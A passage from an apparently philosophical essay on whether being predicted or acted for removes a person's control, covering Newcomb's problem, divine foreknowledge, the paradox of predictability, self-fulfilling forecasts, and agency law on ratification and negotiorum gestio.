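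This also helps with another of MacAskill's objections. He points out that there is no sharp line between a sign, such as a lesion, and a predictor who thinks. If someone gradually made a sign more like a predictor, functional theorists would at some point have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one because of a tiny change. But if dependence comes in degrees, as *Δ* does, the two choices are worth almost the same at the point where the advice changes, so the exact location of that point matters little.

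Causal theorists can accept all of Sjölander's arithmetic. His model has no arrow from Ann's act to the prediction, and he calls it logically impossible for the act to affect the prediction, because the prediction comes first. The prediction depends on how she was already disposed to decide. So the result supports teaching people to take one box, but it doesn't show that Ann, once she is standing in front of the boxes, controls what is in them.

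Neal defends taking both boxes whenever the predictor bases its predictions on categories of people. He thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could build such a predictor today. Four yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they have taken a philosophy course and whether they are under 180 centimetres tall, give sixteen categories. The predictor would trick a sample of people from each category into believing they faced a proven predictor, and count how many took one box.

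Neal imagines a town that Norwegians and Italians settled. The two groups differ in religion, reading, diet and much else, and a predictor who uses some of these differences is right 80 per cent of the time. Ann doesn't know which differences matter. Perhaps people who have read *The Divine Comedy* lean towards one box, or perhaps the relevant difference is in bowling. Neal thinks that if she knew the full explanation, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible explanation, he concludes that she should take both even without knowing which is true.

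In his simplest case, the predictor makes a single prediction for everyone in a city. It fills all the closed boxes if most people there would take one box, and none if most would take both. Ann knows that 80 per cent of them will make the same choice, but not which choice. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is good evidence of what the majority does, so an evidential theorist would take one box. Yet either everybody gets the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. A functional theorist would first have to ask how many of the others reason as Ann does.

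Neal changes his advice when the predictor is almost never wrong. A choice can depend on whether an old memory happens to come to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. So Neal argues that to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, a predictor would have to simulate Ann's thoughts in detail, along with the room she is in. If consciousness depends only on how a mind works, not on what it is made of, the simulated Ann is conscious too, and Ann can't tell which of the two she is.

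Suppose Ann thinks she is equally likely to be the real Ann or the simulation, and wants the real Ann to be rich in either case. If she is the real Ann, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain from taking one box is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. So a causal theorist should also take one box, because of what that choice can be expected to cause.

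Neal and the functional theorists therefore agree about eye colour and detailed simulation, but they disagree about Ann's old friend, who follows her reasoning without creating a second Ann. Functional theorists think he runs a rough version of her procedure, while Neal would presumably consider him just a good judge of character.

The friend learned how Ann reasons by watching her reason on other days, so she influenced his prediction in much the way that people influence their reputations. That influence may be worth a great deal of money. But it has already had its effect by the time she faces the boxes, so "control" seems too strong a word for what she has left. The case for using the word is strongest with the copied programs, because all of the deliberation happens in both rooms.

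The difference between the two predictors also matters when doctors predict what a patient would choose. If they withhold a treatment because most men of his age refuse it, they would have withheld it even if he would have accepted it. If they instead work through his reasons as he would have, they would have treated him had his reasons favored treatment, as Pettit's second condition requires. A defender of the fourth view could add that the patient has in a sense decided, because the doctors have completed his reasoning. This is harder to accept than the same claim about Ann, because she eventually does her own reasoning, and her choice shows whether her friend got it right. If the patient never does his own reasoning, the doctors have nothing to check their version against.

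## The view that being predicted takes away control

The fifth view is that being predicted takes control away from Ann. If somebody already knew yesterday what you will do tomorrow, it seems too late for you to do anything else, however long you think about it tonight. The fourth view, by contrast, is that a predictor who follows Ann's reasoning gives her control over a box that he filled yesterday.

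The traditional version of this worry, in which God is the predictor, also interests nonreligious philosophers because it is hard to say where the argument goes wrong. Nelson Pike, whose 1965 paper began the modern debate, admitted that the conclusion "seems intuitively false". Knowing what someone will do doesn't seem to interfere with them.

### The argument from infallible foreknowledge

Suppose Ruth's phone will ring at nine tomorrow morning and she will answer it. God already believed this yesterday, and God's beliefs are infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) uses a case like this to set out an argument that Ruth will not answer freely. With some of its ten steps combined, the argument runs as follows:

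1. Yesterday God infallibly believed that Ruth would answer the phone.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what has already happened.
3. So nobody can now do anything about God's having believed this.
4. Because God cannot be mistaken, God's belief guarantees that Ruth will answer.
5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, then nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
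6. So Ruth cannot do anything except answer.
7. People who cannot do otherwise do not act freely.
8. So Ruth will not answer freely.

Anyone who is married must have a spouse, but it doesn't follow that anyone had to marry. Hunt (1999), in *On Augustine's Way Out*, calls the first kind of necessity hypothetical and the second absolute. It is therefore a mistake to go straight from "God knows that Ruth will answer" to "Ruth must answer". The eight-step argument avoids this mistake by adding that God's belief is in the past and nobody can change it. If God has always had the belief, then even before Ruth was born it was too late for her to avoid answering.

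Philosophers largely agree that the conclusion follows from the premises. Step 4 only spells out what "infallible" means, and few people have denied step 5, so most replies deny step 1, step 2 or step 7.

### Is there anything to know yet?

Aristotle discussed whether it can already be true that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. On a common reading, he held that the statement is neither true nor false if nothing yet settles the matter. If the same goes for Ruth answering her phone, then yesterday there was no truth about whether she would answer, so God had no such truth to believe, and step 1 is false.

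The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* gives a difficult example for this reply. The horse Red Rum won the Grand National in 1973. If someone had said in 1972 that Red Rum would win the next year, most of us would say that the speaker was right at the time, even though they couldn't have known. The reply also implies that God knows less than many believers would like. Open theists accept this because they think God takes risks and can be surprised. But they protect Ruth's freedom by denying that anyone could infallibly predict her free acts, so they leave open whether such a prediction would take her freedom away.

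Boethius, writing in the sixth century, also denied step 1, but he rejected the word "yesterday", because he thought that God is outside time and sees the whole of history at once. Aquinas compared God to the centre of a circle, which stands in the same relation to every point on the circumference.

Linda Zagzebski objects that Ruth may be no more able to do anything about a timeless belief than about a past one. Peter van Inwagen adds that even a timeless God could put a stone slab in the world inscribed with what she will do, and the slab would exist in time. Philosophers can also restate the argument with "Gud", an imaginary being who has infallible beliefs and lives in time. Boethius may have been right about God, but his reply doesn't settle whether Gud's beliefs would take away Ruth's control.

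### Can a past belief depend on a future act?

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham accepted that God had the belief yesterday but denied that step 2 applies to everything we say about the past. Suppose Ruth went to Paris last year and will never go again. Then it is a fact about last year that she visited Paris for the last time. But she can still buy a ticket and go back, in which case last year's visit would not have been her last.

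Philosophers call facts of this kind soft because they are partly about the future, whereas hard facts are wholly about the past. Ockham's followers argue that God's beliefs about tomorrow are soft, since God could not have held them unless tomorrow turned out a certain way.

Philosophers have found it difficult to say which facts are soft. Marilyn Adams, who revived Ockham's reply in 1967, suggested that a fact is soft if it entails something about the future. But the fact that Jack sat down yesterday entails that he won't sit down for the first time tomorrow, so her test would make even that fact soft, and every other fact too. Later definitions avoided this result but became very elaborate.

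The larger difficulty is that a belief someone held yesterday seems as fixed now as an explosion last week. If we remove the words "for the last time" from the description of Ruth's trip, we are left with a visit that nobody can undo. It is hard to find anything similar to remove from God's belief. Michael Nelson proposed in 2024 that God had the thought of Ruth answering whether or not she would answer, and that only God's affirming it depends on what she does. But affirming something yesterday also looks like a past event. Ockham's reply needs some reason, apart from the wish to escape the argument, for treating this event differently from other past events.

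A reply meant to supply the reason goes back to Origen of Alexandria, an early Christian theologian. Origen held that God knows things will happen because they are going to happen, not the other way around. Trenton Merricks and others have recently built on this idea, saying that past events limit what Ruth can do only if those events don't depend on what she does. If she were going to let the phone ring, God would have believed that instead. She can't change the past, since there is only one, but the past would have been different if she were going to act differently. People who think Ann controls the contents of her box say much the same about the predictor.

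Patrick Todd tested this reply by imagining that God punished you yesterday for something you will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act just as the belief does. But you have already suffered it, and there seems to be nothing you can do about that, so it is hard to see how you could still avoid the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank teller whose alarm sends its signal back in time, so the police are already on their way before she presses the button. It seems that she could leave the button alone only if a fault had triggered the alarm at the police station, and an infallible believer has no such faults.

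Defenders of the reply say that our intuitions about such cases come from a world in which the past never depends on the future. Andrew Law proposes replacing the principle that the past is fixed with the principle that only what is independent of our acts is fixed. His principle fits the ordinary cases equally well, so neither side can easily prove the other wrong. Origen's point shows that it would be odd to blame God's belief for what Ruth does, but it is less clear that his point gives her a way to do anything else.

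### Could Ruth be free with no alternative?

Augustine accepted that what God foreknows has to happen, but denied that this makes it unfree. He argued that foreseeing what someone will do doesn't force them to do it, just as remembering a past action doesn't force it to have happened. Hunt reads him as denying step 7. On this reading, Ruth can't avoid answering, but she answers freely because nothing compels her.

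Frankfurt said the same about Jones, who could not have avoided his action even though Black never interfered. Foreknowledge may be an even better example than Frankfurt's, because God would not interfere whatever Ruth decided and needs no sign like Jones's twitch, whose reliability critics could question.

Hunt has since turned this into a dilemma for anyone who uses the argument. If the argument fails before step 6, Ruth can do otherwise, and the argument doesn't threaten her control. If it reaches step 6, she can't do otherwise, but the belief that makes this so played no part in her decision to answer. She answered because she wanted to talk to the caller, so she is a counterexample to step 7.

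Zagzebski thinks the comparison with Black is weaker than it looks. Frankfurt's example works because Black does nothing but would have intervened if things had gone differently. Foreknowledge wouldn't affect what happens in either situation, so people who accept Frankfurt's verdict about Jones needn't accept it about Ruth. Hunt replies that Ruth's case doesn't need to resemble Jones's, as long as her lack of alternatives plays no part in what she does.

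Todd asks how God could have known. If God knew because causes already in place would make Ruth answer, those causes do explain her act and might well make her unfree. If there were no such causes, it is mysterious how God could be certain about her and not merely lucky. A determinist can make the same argument from causes alone by replacing God's belief in step 1 with the state of the universe a thousand years ago.

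So the argument shows at most that Ruth can't do otherwise while the whole past stays as it was. If control means that what happens follows what a person decides, she has it, because she answers as a result of deciding to. Defenders of the fifth view will say that control also requires that more than one decision was open to her. It is reasonable to want that, but God's belief doesn't deprive her of it.

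### When the predictor can be wrong

People can be wrong when they predict one another. A student who has read the calendar knows when term begins, but she could have turned out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this kind of foreknowledge does not threaten freedom, because it does not guarantee what will happen.

Suppose Ruth's sister predicted yesterday that Ruth would answer the phone. Step 2 applies to the sister's belief as much as to God's, since nobody can now change what she thought. But step 4 fails, because the belief is consistent with Ruth letting the phone ring, in which case her sister would have been wrong.

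If the sister is right 99 times in 100, her prediction is good evidence of what Ruth will do, but evidence doesn't prevent Ruth from acting differently. The figure therefore doesn't support even the weaker claim that Ruth is 99 per cent unable to do otherwise. Suppose Ruth's mother rings every morning at nine. Ruth likes talking to her, but on one morning in a hundred she is in a bad mood and lets the phone ring. She could do that on the other ninety-nine mornings too, but she doesn't want to.

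Now suppose instead that Ruth has a compulsion to answer phones, which lets up on one morning in a hundred. Her sister would have the same record, but this time Ruth would lack control on most mornings, and she would lack it even if she had no sister. To tell whether someone predictable has control, we therefore have to know why they are predictable.

### The device that does the opposite

Ruth knew of none of these predictions. If her sister had announced at breakfast that Ruth would answer the phone, Ruth could have let it ring out of mischief.

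Even a machine can defy a prediction it is given. A box with a red lamp and a green lamp could be built to light the green lamp when it receives the prediction "red", and the red lamp when it receives "green". In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace described a predictor that knows the position and motion of every particle and can calculate everything that follows. If determinism is true, such a predictor should be able to say which lamp will light, but any prediction it gives the box will be false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

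Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the lamp that lights, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The box makes sure that *A* = 1 − *P*. The prediction is correct only if *P* = *A*, which would require

*P* = 1 − *P*.

The only solution is ½, and there is no lamp for that.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver because of his bad record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, so he takes more care and proves the agent wrong. Scriven then imagined a man who cares more about proving his predictor wrong than about any difference between his options. This man knows what information the predictor has, so he can work out the prediction without being told.

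Suppose the information available to a man implies that he will marry his girlfriend. He works this out and doesn't marry her. So the information must either contain a falsehood or imply nothing about whom he will marry, and nobody can rationally use it to make a correct prediction. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because he can work it out himself. Scriven concluded that determinism is false if it means that everything is predictable in principle. The man's choice has a cause, and people can explain the choice afterwards, but they can't know it in advance.

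Whatever the predictor's final answer is, the man repeats the calculation and does something else. Allowing for his contrariness and predicting the reverse doesn't help the predictor, because the man will work out that step too.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a different weakness in Scriven's proof. The predictor has to work out what the man will do, which includes his attempt to work out the prediction, and the man has to repeat everything the predictor does. So the longer either of them calculates, the longer the other needs. Given enough time, either can beat an opponent who must stop at noon. But Scriven's proof needs both to finish when they face each other, and that doesn't follow.

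Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be someone who would escape it, but deny that this means one person could escape every predictor. They seem to be right, and their point makes Scriven's man much less mysterious. But it doesn't affect the box with the lamps, which just waits for the prediction to arrive and doesn't calculate anything.

### Predicting from inside the world

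Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the puzzle in 2010 by asking where the predictor is. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits them with showing how much depends on the prediction being a physical event. Someone watching from outside the universe could foresee that the predictor inside will say "red" and that the green lamp will then light, because the box never receives the outsider's prediction. So the facts can determine which lamp will light even though the predictor inside can't correctly announce it.

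Scriven had discussed a similar onlooker and pointed out that a contrary person who knew what the onlooker knew could defy the onlooker as well. But someone with *n* options can defy at most *n* − 1 different predictions at once. If one person tells the box "red" and another tells it "green", one of them will be right.

Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that determinism does not guarantee that a perfect predictor can exist inside the world. Under determinism, the total state of the universe fixes what happens next. A predictor could examine one star after another and still not know whether anything else might interfere. Special relativity sets a stricter limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so when the predictor makes its prediction, it cannot yet have received signals from some of the events that could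 still affect the outcome.

Dorst replies that the predictor doesn't need to *know* the state of the universe, because it might guess. Suppose it surveys everything it can find, assumes there is nothing else, and happens to be right. If it then calculates correctly, its prediction should be correct, yet the box will still falsify it. Dorst also imagines a simple universe, made of square cells and with clearly labelled edges, where a patient inhabitant could check every cell.

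Dorst's own explanation relies on a view, taken from Hume's followers, that laws of nature summarise everything that happens rather than making it happen. The laws therefore depend on future events too, as a melody depends on all its notes, including those the musician hasn't played yet. The box's behaviour is part of what the laws summarise. So if the predictor has the right facts and calculates correctly, but the box proves it wrong, the predictor must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst admits that this works only if the future doesn't exist yet, which is a large assumption to make just to explain two lamps.

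*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) offers a much simpler diagnosis. Suppose the predictor announces which lamp will light by pressing a red or a green button, and the wires are crossed, so that the green button lights the red lamp and vice versa. A predictor who knows the wiring knows what each button will do. But no amount of knowledge lets it announce a correct prediction, because pressing green counts as predicting that the green lamp will light, and the same press lights the red one.

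This seems the best explanation of the paradox, and it covers Dorst's lucky guesser. Even a predictor with good information about the universe will be wrong if every answer it can give brings about the opposite. Syrakos also argues that a physical system can't predict itself perfectly, even when no device is set up to contradict it. This further limits predictors that are part of what they predict, but they can still be right about many other things. For example, an astronomer can predict Jupiter's orbit because the calculations have too small an effect on it to matter.

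### What defiance shows about free will

Defying a prediction doesn't show that a person has free will. Syrakos, who would like people to be more than physical systems, considers an experiment in which a computer simulates his body and predicts that in two minutes he will get something from the fridge. He reads the prediction and stays at his desk. A box with crossed wires can also defy a prediction, and nobody thinks it has free will. Syrakos concludes that the paradox helps neither those who think free will is compatible with determinism nor those who think it isn't.

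A person doesn't have to defy a prediction to act freely, either. If a friend tells a woman that she will visit her father on Sunday, and the woman goes because she wants to see him, she acts as freely as if the friend had said nothing.

Rummens and Cuypers make the more modest claim that even in a deterministic universe, people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions that others reveal to them. A person can hear the prediction, consider who made it and why, and then go along with it or not. This seems to be a kind of control, and it is more than the box has, since the box can never go along with a prediction.

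Ismael goes further and thinks that the ability to defy predictions captures much of what we mean by being free. She compares a decision to a prediction that makes itself true. A computer that has to predict what answer is about to appear on its own screen will be correct whatever it displays. The facts don't restrict its answer, so it may as well choose the one with the best effects. Someone asking "What will I decide?" is in the same position. They can't get the answer wrong, as other people can, because they answer the question by deciding.

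This explains why people can't treat their own decisions as facts they are waiting to discover. A determinist who denies free will can accept all of this and still say that earlier events settled what the person would decide. The paradox can't refute that, since in a deterministic universe earlier events also settled which lamp would light.

The paradox does count against the fifth view when the person hears the prediction. Once Ruth's sister tells Ruth her prediction, Ruth has one more piece of information and the same choice as before. She would lose control only if she responded like the box. The box can defy any prediction it is given, so anyone who wants the green lamp can get it by saying "red", and whoever gives the box its predictions controls what it does. A teenager who always does the opposite of what his father predicts can be controlled in the same way once his father notices.

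### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Many published predictions are about groups. An election forecast may affect who votes, and a forecast of high prices may lead farmers to plant more, which lowers the price. In 1954 Herbert Simon asked whether a published election forecast could still be right after voters had reacted to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked the same question more generally, using the market for a commodity. All three concluded that a correct forecast exists under fairly mild conditions.

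Suppose a town's newspaper forecasts each week what share of the residents will go to the beach on Sunday. The residents dislike crowds. If the forecast is *x*, the share who actually go is

*f*(*x*) = 0.7 − 0.4*x*.

Suppose also that 60 per cent would go if there were no forecast. If the newspaper privately works this out and prints it, some people stay at home and only 46 per cent go. The newspaper has made its own forecast false. What it needs is a number that stays true after people have read it, so that *x* = *f*(*x*):

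*x* = 0.7 − 0.4*x*, so 1.4*x* = 0.7, and *x* = 0.5.

If the newspaper prints 50 per cent, then 50 per cent go.

The result doesn't depend on these figures. Turnout can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So turnout minus the forecast, *f*(*x*) − *x*, is at least zero when *x* = 0 and at most zero when *x* = 1. In the example it falls from 0.7 to −0.7. If a small change in the forecast never makes turnout jump, the difference must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast will come true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

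The theorem doesn't apply to the box with two lamps because the box's response jumps. It accepts only the forecasts 0 and 1, and *f*(0) = 1 while *f*(1) = 0. The same is true of a contrary man who goes to the beach if the newspaper says he won't and stays at home if it says he will, so no published forecast of whether he will go can be correct.

Scriven thought that a man could defy the newspaper's predictions even if it printed probabilities. He argued that if someone predicts that the man will do something *r* per cent of the time, he can do it (100 − *r*) per cent of the time instead. But this fails when *r* is 50, because the man then does what the forecast said. To defy every forecast, he needs a rule that makes his frequency jump at some point as the forecast rises. For example, he could always do it when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and never do it when the forecast is higher.

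### Finding the forecast that works

It is one thing for a correct forecast to exist and another to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that anyone who could make a correct private prediction had overcome the main difficulty. Palacio-Vera objects that on their account the forecaster must also know how people will respond, which includes how many of them believe the forecast. Suppose half the residents ignore the newspaper and go to the beach at the usual rate of 60 per cent. Turnout is then

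½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.7 − 0.4*x*) = 0.65 − 0.2*x*,

and the forecast that comes true is about 54 per cent, not 50.

The newspaper may be able to learn this by trial and error. Suppose everyone believes it again, and each week it prints the previous week's turnout as its forecast. If it first forecasts 70 per cent, 42 per cent go. It then forecasts 42 per cent and 53.2 per cent go, and when it forecasts 53.2 per cent, 48.7 per cent go. Each error is two-fifths the size of the last, so the forecasts soon settle near 50 per cent. The errors shrink because the residents react mildly. They would grow if raising the forecast by one percentage point lowered turnout by more than one point.

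Public prediction can be harder in real economies than in the town. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets in which traders are uncertain about the future. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

A recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves the more hopeful result that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, with a manageable amount of computing, however their predictions affect what happens. This holds even for the contrary man, because a forecaster can be accurate on average without being right in any particular week. Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each week to decide whether to forecast a 49 or a 51 per cent chance that he will go. He goes whenever it prints 49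 and stays at home whenever it prints 51. Over a year he goes about half the time, which is close to the average forecast, although each week he does what the newspaper called less likely.

The beach forecast also doesn't reduce anyone's control over how they spend Sunday. It predicts that half the town will go, but not which half, and each resident can read it and decide whether to go.

When people want to do what everyone else does, however, a forecast can bring about what it predicts. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and gives bank runs as an example. If a trusted forecaster says that most depositors will withdraw their money, each has a reason to hurry to the bank, and the forecast comes true. A forecast that most will leave their money in the bank also comes true. Every depositor may want the bank to survive, but whether there is a run depends on what the forecaster chooses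 to publish.

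## Whether the person must know what is done for them

A depositor who reads a forecast of a bank run can at least decide how to respond, but people often can't respond to what others do on their behalf because they don't know about it. How much control they lose this way depends on what they don't know.

Suppose a woman leaves her house empty from April to August. Any of five things might happen while she is away:

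1. Before leaving, she asks a caretaker to keep the house in good order. He orders a new gutter and never mentions it.
2. She appoints nobody. A storm damages the roof, and a neighbour orders a repair in her name. She would approve if she knew.
3. She comes home, hears the whole story from the neighbour, and accepts the repair.
4. The neighbour pays for the repair himself and never tells her.
5. The neighbour orders the repair, but she would have stopped him, because she means to pull the house down in the autumn.

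The first four views of control ask different questions about these cases.

| Case | Did she authorise it? | Did it follow her preference? | Did she decide it? | Did someone repeat her reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker's gutter | Yes | If he went by what she wants | She decided only to appoint him | If he thought it through as she would |
| The repair she would approve | No | If he went by what she wants | No | If he thought it through as she would |
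| The repair she accepts later | Only afterwards | If he went by what she wants | She decided only to accept it | If he thought it through as she would |
| The repair she never hears of | No | If he went by what she wants | No | If he thought it through as she would |
| The repair she would have stopped | No | No | No | No, or he made a mistake |

If control means that the outcome follows her preference, or that someone repeats her reasoning, then her control over the repair depends on what the caretaker or the neighbour was thinking, and is the same whether she hears of it in August or never. Her knowledge matters more on the other two views, because she can't authorise or decide something she has never heard of unless she has appointed someone to deal with such things.

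The fifth view, that prediction takes control away, rarely applies here, because in most of these cases she makes no choice about the repair for anyone to have predicted. It would apply only if the neighbour was certain, when he rang the roofer, that she would accept the repair in August.

Courts have dealt with disputes like these since Roman times, usually over money. Judges decide whom an agreement binds and who must pay, which is a different question from who had control. Their rulings show how far an act can count as someone's own when that person had no say in it.

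### Acts under a general mandate

The caretaker's gutter is the easiest case. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to act as he does. The homeowner asked for a house in good order, so the caretaker can reasonably believe that she wants a working gutter, and the contract for it is hers. She doesn't have to consent to each deal separately. *Ratification*, by the legal scholar DeMott, describes such general consent as lurking in the background of an agent's dealings.

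This rule protects a principal even when she is absent. If the caretaker hears in May that she plans to demolish the house, he should conclude that she no longer wants a new gutter, and his authority to order one ends even though she hasn't told him anything. American law therefore combines authorisation with some tracking of what the principal wants.

She also has to know more when the caretaker's interests conflict with hers. If he wants to give the work to his own firm, she must consent to that deal, or at least to deals of that type. He must first tell her the facts that would affect her judgment, unless she has made clear that she already knows them or doesn't want to know.

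Under the Restatement, a principal's withdrawal of an agent's authority takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The spokesperson in Garcia-Godinez's example, who announced a price because she hadn't heard that her employer now forbade it, therefore presumably still had authority, contrary to what Garcia-Godinez suggests.

A principal can even be bound by an order she has forbidden. Suppose the homeowner once told a roofer to take instructions from the caretaker. She later dismisses the caretaker, but nobody tells the roofer, and the caretaker then orders a new roof in her name. He no longer has actual authority, but she has to pay for the roof because he still has apparent authority. The roofer reasonably believes the caretaker may act for her, and that belief comes from what she told the roofer.

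Hobbes would have made the roofer bear the loss for failing to check. Apparent authority makes the homeowner bear it, which seems fairer, since she gave the roofer the wrong impression and could have corrected it with a phone call. Even if she never told the roofer anything, she may be liable if he justifiably acted on his belief to his detriment and she either carelessly caused that belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. In these cases she could have prevented the order, but she had no influence over which roof the caretaker chose.

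Software can also do things in a person's name that the person did not foresee. In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to use (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected and the user knew nothing of the individual steps. Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Recent rulings bear on this only indirectly. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to hold a company to its chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan if the chatbot's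 information proved wrong, but the company had provided the chatbot to answer questions, not to make contracts. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) describes an American appeals court's ruling of August 2026 that when shoppers send Perplexity's AI agent to Amazon's website, the shoppers, not Perplexity, probably "access" Amazon's computers. That ruling was preliminary, applied anti-hacking law, and concerned tasks the users had requested.

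### Approving it afterwards

The neighbour had no authority of either kind when he ordered the roof repair in June. But if the homeowner accepts the order in August, she ratifies it. According to DeMott, ratification binds a principal as if the agent had had actual authority when he acted. The contract with the roofer therefore counts as hers from June, although she knew nothing about it then.

A person can ratify an act done for her only if she knows the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, an instruction for American juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. Benefiting from the act may not be enough. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), an agent exceeded his authority in buying property, and the principal took the property and sold it before learning what the agent had done. The court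 held that the principal had not ratified the purchase.

The principal must also approve that particular act. DeMott describes a Colorado lawyer who settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement. In 2008 an appeals court held that the client had not clearly ratified it, since nothing he signed indicated that accepting the fund's money would approve what his lawyer had done.

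These requirements make ratification a real choice. In one way, the homeowner has more control than the investor with a general mandate, who is bound by each trade as soon as his agent makes it. If the neighbour had agreed to sell the homeowner's boat, the homeowner could wait to see whether boat prices rose before deciding whether to ratify. DeMott compares this power to a financial option and notes that legal systems limit it in different ways. The buyer can withdraw before the homeowner ratifies in the United States, but not in England. In Germany, the buyer can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.

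But in August she controls only whether the contract binds her, not what the neighbour did in June. Two neighbours might order the same repair for different reasons. The first orders it because he knows she would want it, and would have left the roof alone if she had preferred that. The second orders it because water is running off her roof onto his wall, and would have ordered it even if she had begged him not to. If she comes home, learns all the facts, and ratifies the order, the contract becomes hers to the same extent and from the same day in June in both cases, but only the first neighbour's order depended on what she wanted.

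An act can therefore legally become someone's own even if that person had no influence on it when it was done. But if she has lost her job by August, she may refuse to ratify the first neighbour's order, and the contract is then not hers, even though her wishes guided him when he made it.

Whether the June contract is the homeowner's depends partly on whether she ratifies it in August. Ratifying it doesn't change what the neighbour said to the roofer in June. It changes the past only in the way that Ruth's trip to Paris stops being her last when she buys another ticket.

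The separation is even clearer when the principal could not have decided anything at the time. In American, French, Belgian and Dutch law, a principal needs legal capacity only when she ratifies. So if the homeowner had been unconscious in June and recovered by August, she could still ratify the contract. Hobbes held a similar view about people who regain their reason and approve what their guardians did. English and Scots law also require her to have had capacity in June, which DeMott considers unwarranted where the principal is an individual. DeMott is probably right, since under that rule someone could lose a good bargain just because she was ill when another person made it.

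A person can ratify an act without being glad of it. In an example from the Restatement, an agent lends his principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal ratifies the loan by filing a claim for the money in the bankruptcy, because otherwise she might lose all of it. She may still wish the agent had never made the loan. The Restatement allows for this, since filing the claim does not release the agent from liability to her.

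### The absent homeowner

If the homeowner neither gave the neighbour authority nor ratifies what he did, it is less obvious whether she owes him anything. Roman lawyers treated such cases as *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) traces the institution to the duties that Romans felt towards close associates and clients. A core case was repairing a dilapidated house. The person who steps in is the *gestor*, and the person whose affairs they manage is the *dominus*. Many legal systems descended from Roman law still have some version of *negotiorum gestio*.

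Suppose the homeowner's house is in such a country. The neighbour pays a roofer €900 and spends €100 on tarpaulins. He sells some old copper from the roof for €60, and carelessly breaks a greenhouse pane that costs €140 to replace. If he was justified in stepping in, she owes him his expenses of €1,000. He owes her the €60 he received for her copper and €140 for the pane. He must also give her an account of what he did. After they settle up, she pays him

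€1,000 − €60 − €140 = €800.

If he still owes the roofer money, he can ask her to relieve him of that debt.

Lawyers disagree about whether she should also pay him for his time. French and Scots law don't recognise such a claim, but German law sometimes does. During the twentieth century many European courts began to award some pay to professionals. French and German judges later became stricter, mainly because of people who provided unwanted medical services or tracked down heirs without being asked.

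The neighbour can recover his expenses only if he was justified in interfering, but in most of these systems the homeowner can claim the €60 and the €140 even if the interference was unjustified. Jansen explains that owners need more protection against selfish meddlers than against well-meaning friends.

Her presumed will matters here. Lawyers have traditionally asked whether the helper acted usefully or reasonably, or whether the act matched the owner's will and best interest. If she planned to demolish the house, a new roof is useless to her and she would have refused it. On the usual approach, the neighbour then can't recover his €1,000, even if he couldn't have known her plans. Some theorists would repay a helper who made an honest and careful mistake, but Jansen reports that this idea has never been accepted and leads to very implausible results. The helper therefore bears the risk of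 misjudging what the owner wants, which seems right, since she didn't ask him to guess.

From the eighteenth century, some lawyers went further and treated the arrangement as an imaginary contract, based on the helper's intention to act for the owner and the owner's presumed consent. More recently, economists have described it as the contract the two would have made if they could have negotiated. On these accounts, the neighbour may only prevent harm. He can have the owner's roof repaired, but he can't repaint her front door and bill her for it, even if it needs painting.

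If she would have agreed to the repair, that helps explain why it is fair for her to pay for it, but presumed consent isn't a kind of consent. The rule resembles Pettit's idea of indirect control, since her preference affects what she owes. But if the repair happens to suit her, the neighbour recovers his expenses even if he never thought about what she wanted, at least in systems where only the result matters.

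Repaying him doesn't make the roofer's contract hers either. He made it, and she owes him money because of it. But some legal systems in the French tradition let a justified helper make contracts that bind the owner directly, so the contract can be hers even though she didn't authorise it beforehand or approve it afterwards.

### Why the common law is more reluctant

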